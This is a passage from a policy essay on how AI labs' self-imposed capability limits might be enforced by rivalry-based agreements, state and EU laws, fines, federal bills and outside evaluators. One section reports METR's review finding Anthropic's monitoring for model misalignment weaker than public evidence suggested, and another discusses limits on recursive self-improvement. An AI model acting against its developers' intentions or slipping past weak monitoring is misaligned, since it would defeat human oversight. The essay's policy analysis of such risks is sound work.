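| Loss per character, if the passage has 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, Lab B would have to stop and Lab A could continue, although their models predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character instead removes the difference, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment in his study. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to the complaint, saying that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith should not leave the other side to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

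Kaplan thinks that for now, outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. A slope shows how quickly a lab is improving, so it could support a speed limit like the one Amodei wants, but not Pachocki's limits, which depend on whether a lab has reached a fixed level. Checking this would require a common test text that none of the labs had seen. The outside evaluators who already work inside some labs could keep the text secret and run the test.

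### Whether the problem is rivals rather than weak will

Many people at AI labs would say that the problem is competition, not self-control, because managers would gladly wait but their competitors won't. A small example shows which part of this objection is right. Two firms decide each quarter whether to wait or scale up. The table gives one firm's profit.

| | Rival waits | Rival scales up |
|---|---|---|
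| Firm waits | 3 | 0 |
| Firm scales up | 5 | 1 |

Each firm earns more by scaling up, whatever its rival does, but both earn less when both scale up than when both wait, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie and Monterosso compared a person's successive selves to players in a repeated version of the same game. The comparison fails in an important way, because a person who waits today and gives in next month keeps what she gained by waiting, while a firm that waits as its rival scales up gets nothing and the rival profits from its restraint.

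Bundling four choices made waiting look better for the impatient agent in the earlier example, but it makes waiting look worse for a firm whose rival always scales up. Four quarters of waiting bring the firm 0 and four quarters of scaling up bring it 4. The gap grows as the firm looks further ahead, no matter how much willpower it has.

Karnofsky thinks some of Anthropic's competitors would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Against such a rival, a lab that keeps a strict promise gets the 0 in the table. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so he may underestimate its competitors, but a lab would take a large risk by assuming he is wrong.

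If the risk of disaster from each scale-up lowers both firms' expected payoffs by d units, a firm that scales up while its rival waits gets 5 − d. When d is greater than 2, waiting is better whatever the rival does. A lab that expected losses that large would stop even without an agreement. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it implies that they expect such losses from the last steps. An agreement matters more for the earlier steps, where managers think the danger is smaller or disagree about it.

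### What a shared limit adds

Firms that meet repeatedly can sustain waiting if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose each firm waits as long as the other does, and scales up forever once the other has broken the agreement. Let w be the weight a firm gives to the next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. Waiting is worthwhile if

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

The left side is the value of earning 3 every quarter. The right side is the value of earning 5 once and then 1 every quarter after that. The condition holds if w is at least 0.5.

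Weak-willed managers will break even a fair agreement with a trustworthy rival if they give next quarter's profit less than half the weight of this quarter's. Rivalry and impatience are compatible explanations here, because an impatient firm is also a worse partner. Cooperation, like a personal rule, is also harder to sustain if managers think the race will soon end.

Speed of detection matters too. If a firm can cheat for two quarters before its rival notices, w has to be at least 0.71. A common measure would therefore help even if it didn't make managers more patient, because each lab could see sooner whether the other had crossed the line. That benefit disappears if a lab can report 0.82 for a model whose true loss is 0.69, since it would keep collecting 5 until someone found out. Manipulation is therefore a bigger problem for an agreement between rivals than for a lab's private rule,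 because a lab that evades its own rule cheats only itself.

A fixed penalty would do more. In the table, a fine of more than 2 for every forbidden scale-up would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did, and would deter even a competitor that saw a pause as an opportunity. But someone has to be able to impose it on every serious developer. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to staff three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree. If one stays out, the others face the right-hand column of the table and will probably want an escape clause for that case.

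The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan is a small example of cooperation between rivals. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures although he knew they would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Twelve days later Kaplan said he was "responding in kind" and published Anthropic's curve, and oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share more data with OpenAI and others. A lab gives up much less by disclosing data than by stopping, so this is only weak evidence that either lab would stop if the other did. The disclosures do give each lab a way to start noticing if the other speeds up.

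## Laws and outside evaluators that hold labs to their rules

A fixed fine could make waiting the better choice even for a lab that expects its rivals to race ahead, but labs cannot fine one another. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety policy. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a code that goes further. The three states enforce whatever capability limits a lab has written, but they set none themselves and let the lab rewrite its own.

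### What the four texts require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must describe, among other topics, its capability thresholds, its safeguards against catastrophic risks and its protection of unreleased models from theft. The company chooses the thresholds. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

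The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this wording. The Illinois act also requires a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require one.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could begin demanding information, examining models and ordering recalls on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

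| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2026 for enforcement |
| What the lab publishes | Its framework, and risk summaries with each release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the risk must also be acceptable |
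| How it changes the framework | Publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | The same | The same | Logs the change and its reasons, and sends regulators the full text within five business days |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

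The fine in the table comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. The Code itself sets no fines.

All three states also forbid labs from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why.

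### A lab that amends its rule and then trains

Suppose a lab has promised to protect a model against theft by foreign governments once the model can do half the work of the lab's researchers. The lab's next model will probably reach that level, and the protection isn't ready. On 1 March the lab raises the threshold to nearly all of the work. It publishes the new text the same day, explaining that its rivals train similar models with weaker protection, and starts training the model on 2 March.

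California would have no grounds for a fine, because the lab has to follow its framework and is following the version in force on 2 March. The lab also published the change sooner than it had to. It had 30 days to publish, so it could have started training before anyone outside knew that the threshold had moved. The law requires the lab to justify the change but sets no standard for the justification. If the lab had started training on 28 February, under the old threshold, it would have broken its own rule and could have been liable for up to $1 million.

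Labs may not have to publish smaller changes. The law requires them to publish only a "material modification", and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law does not define the term. Raising a threshold surely counts. A lab could argue that a new test method does not, although an easier test can loosen a limit as much as a higher threshold can.

One part of California's law could still help by protecting employees who manage catastrophic risks. A lab may not punish them for telling the Attorney General that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if they can't show that it broke a rule. But an Attorney General who received such a warning in this case would have no violation to prosecute.

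New York's law would have the same result, at least at first. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, so the office could define a material modification or require more reporting. It is less clear whether the office could make a lab wait before acting on a change. An earlier version of the law required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model, but the final text dropped this requirement, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

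In Illinois, an independent auditor would read the unredacted framework and probably report that the lab had complied. The auditor checks whether the lab follows its framework and whether its internal controls work, but has no duty to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. An audit would be more useful against a lab that amended its framework only after training, or one whose managers had quietly waived the old threshold. A competent yearly audit would have had a good chance of finding NASA's six launch waivers.

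The state laws therefore make it riskier to break a rule in secret, but they hardly affect a lab that loosens the rule in public. They may even encourage weaker promises. If a state can fine a lab only for breaking its own framework, the lab's lawyers have a reason to keep firm commitments out of it. This may be why OpenAI's strongest promise, to halt development of a Critical model, is missing from the framework it wrote to satisfy California and the EU, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

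### How the European duty differs

A company that signs the EU Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's large-scale risks are acceptable. If the company rewrites its threshold, this duty stays the same, and it has to justify why the new threshold still keeps the risk acceptable. In California, by contrast, a lab that rewrites its threshold also changes its legal duty.

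In the example, the lab would have to send the full framework and its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The explanation that was enough in California would be weak here, because rivals' poor security does not make it acceptable for a foreign government to steal this model.

The company still decides what counts as acceptable, which makes the difference smaller than it looks. But the Code restricts how it decides:

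- Its risk levels have to be measurable and based at least partly on what models can do.
- It has to leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model and for safeguards that fail.
- It has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached.
- For each of the main risks, at least one level has to lie beyond what the model has reached.

The last requirement would prevent OpenAI's current situation, in which Astra has reached the top hacking level in the company's policy. A company relying on the Code would have to define another level.

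Other parts of the Code are more lenient. A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but during training it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses. The Code's security commitments also stop applying to any model less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means that one developer can loosen the duties of all the others by publishing a model. California is stricter about a similar exemption. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model.

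CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code's safety chapter may shape what people expect of AI labs worldwide. The chapter's force will depend on whether the Commission is willing to tell a company that its reasoning is wrong. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and when Spain and Portugal broke the deficit rule, it proposed setting their fines at zero.

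### What the fines are worth to a lab

A fine of $1 million is about 17 hours' revenue for the smallest company that the state laws fully cover, with revenue of just over $500 million a year, and it is trivial for larger labs. The table uses a hypothetical lab that earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add 20%, or $10 billion a year. It shows how long a delay would have to last to cost the lab as much as the largest fine.

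| Largest fine | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation elsewhere) | 53 minutes |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 2.6 hours |
| 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion (EU) | 55 days |

A manager who cared only about money would pay California's fine rather than delay the model by a morning. None of the three states specifies whether a long breach counts as one violation or many, but even 100 violations at $1 million each would cost less than a four-day delay. The fine is also a thousandth of the smallest property loss that the laws count as catastrophic.

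The maximum European fine would outweigh a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced, but not a three-month one. But a company discounts a fine it may never have to pay. If the lab in the example puts the chance of the maximum fine at one in four, the expected fine equals the cost of only about two weeks' delay.

New York originally set its fines ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the reduction on 27 March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect. Legislators, like labs, can loosen a rule before it binds anyone. In this example, the original fines would still have equaled the value of only about nine hours of delay for a first violation and 26 hours for later ones.

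The state laws may deter labs more through publicity than through fines. A lawsuit by an Attorney General would publicize a lab's broken promise to its customers, staff and investors, and might help people who were harmed sue for much larger sums. But this threat, too, is much weaker for labs that change their rules than for labs that break them.

### Bills that would let the government refuse

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

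Federal proposals differ in how much they would leave to the lab. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow.

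Under any of these bills, the lab that raised its threshold on 1 March could no longer be sure of releasing its model. Under the MONITOR Act, it would need the regulator's approval whatever its own framework allowed. But a rule about release comes too late for some dangers. The lab in the example is worried about theft, and a model can be stolen as soon as it is trained. A model can also speed up AI research without being released. The SAFE AI Act addresses this more directly, because evaluators inside the company could notice the problem during training. However, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and labs can change their policies faster than that. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in five months of 2026.

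The White House is already pushing for some outside evaluation without a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An administration can adopt and reverse policies faster than Congress can, so a lab that dislikes the current policy may just wait for it to change.

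### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that a federal law should contain at least five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. They test the models and submit to audits.
3. They let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
4. They obey a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement.
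5. They pace the frontier, meaning that the most advanced models improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

The speed limit would be a longer, compulsory version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic has set itself. It would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, so a lab would lose much less by complying. A regulator would have to decide which models and research the wait covers, and the evaluators in the third principle could give it the evidence.

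Amodei also wants federal law to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He thinks complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had lobbied for a different approach. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder, legally, to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may be easier to support a principle in an essay than in a bill. The bills it supports in 2027 will be better evidence of its position than the essay or the leaked draft.

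### Who can see, publish or stop

Several outsiders can already see some of what happens inside labs. They differ in what they can learn, what they can tell the public, and whether they can hold anything back.

| Outsider | Can it see? | Can it publish? | Can it stop the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | Yes, everything reasonably needed for the audit | The lab publishes the report, with redactions | No |
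| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Yes, much as an employee can | Partly | No |
| METR, as reviewer of a Risk Report | Yes, including some material withheld from the public | Its conclusions, but not all of its evidence | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, through reports and the reviews it requests | No published power to do so | Only in one situation |

Illinois tries to keep labs' auditors independent. A lab and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the lab may not make the fee depend on the result. But the lab still chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and it can hire a different firm the next year. It can also require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. If the Attorney General asks for the report, the lab can redact that copy too, so the state may know less than the auditor.

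Anthropic voluntarily agreed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators inside a company can notice things that published documents would not reveal, such as a test staff postponed or an exception a manager approved by email. But they may not be able to tell anyone else, as METR's staff found when Anthropic redacted most of their most informative evidence about its research.

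The EU Code gives some outside researchers a stronger right to publish. A signatory must let suitable independent evaluators examine its most capable model on the market for free, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. However, the right covers only models already on the market, so it would not have applied to METR's work on Anthropic's internal research.

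METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examines the claim in Anthropic's August report that, as of July, there was little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

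Readers could not have learned that last point from the public report alone, which is a good argument for outside review. But an assurance that depends on models being too weak to do much harm becomes weaker each time a lab scales up its models. METR published its review about three months after the date it covers, and Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to train or release anything in the meantime.

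The Long-Term Benefit Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so it is only loosely an outsider. Its right to reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' behaviour is the closest thing to a veto in the table, but Anthropic can avoid it by using a different argument or rewriting its policy. The trust's power to choose some of the directors may matter more, because directors can replace a chief executive, but the policy doesn't oblige them to act when the trustees are worried.

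An outside evaluator who can inspect a lab's work but can't stop it still has some value. Challenger's launch director never heard about the engineers' objection to launching in the cold. It is harder for managers to settle such a disagreement among themselves when an evaluator can take it straight to the board, a regulator or the public.

### The case against binding labs from outside

The most practical objection is that a law will be out of date before it takes effect. The state laws define an advanced model by the computing power used to train it, and a more efficient lab may build a dangerous model with less. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the Legislature. New York's office can write regulations itself, which is quicker. The EU Code calls for methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that rises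 without any amendment but is vaguer than a number.

This flexibility also lets a regulator loosen a rule, and it may come under pressure to do so just before a valuable release. Legislators could let the regulator tighten a limit immediately but loosen one only after several months' notice and a public explanation. That would give labs some of the protection that locked accounts gave savers, without fixing every number in a statute.

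Critics of regulation also worry about capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they supervise. Large labs have most of the technical knowledge, can afford to lobby, and can hire away officials and evaluators with much higher pay. Evaluators whose access depends on a lab's goodwill have a reason to phrase their findings gently. This fear is reasonable, but it is a weak argument for leaving decisions to the labs, which already have a direct interest in the outcome. A coalition letter of 16 September 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argues that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It asks the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

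Some features of these laws and bills make capture harder. New York requires labs to share the running costs of its AI office, so no single lab can threaten to withdraw funding. If federal law leaves stronger state laws in place, a company that wins over one regulator still has to deal with the others. Courts that hear damages claims are also a check, since a lab cannot lobby a judge the way it can lobby an agency.

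The hardest objection is that the law does not reach every rival. A law binds competitors in the same country equally, which removes the main weakness of a voluntary pause. New York's law also covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state, so a company that still sells there cannot escape it by moving its headquarters. But a Chinese lab that trains models at home and does not need American customers can ignore both state and federal law in the US.

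Amodei shares this concern but still thinks the United States has room for some delay. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the country can slow China down in other ways, such as by limiting chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which would use up a sixth to a third of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Several measures together could use up the whole lead, and the pressure to loosen them would then be intense.

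National law can therefore bind American labs for a while, but a longer slowdown would need an agreement with China. Amodei's plan includes one. So far the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which may help after an accident but does not commit either country to slow down.
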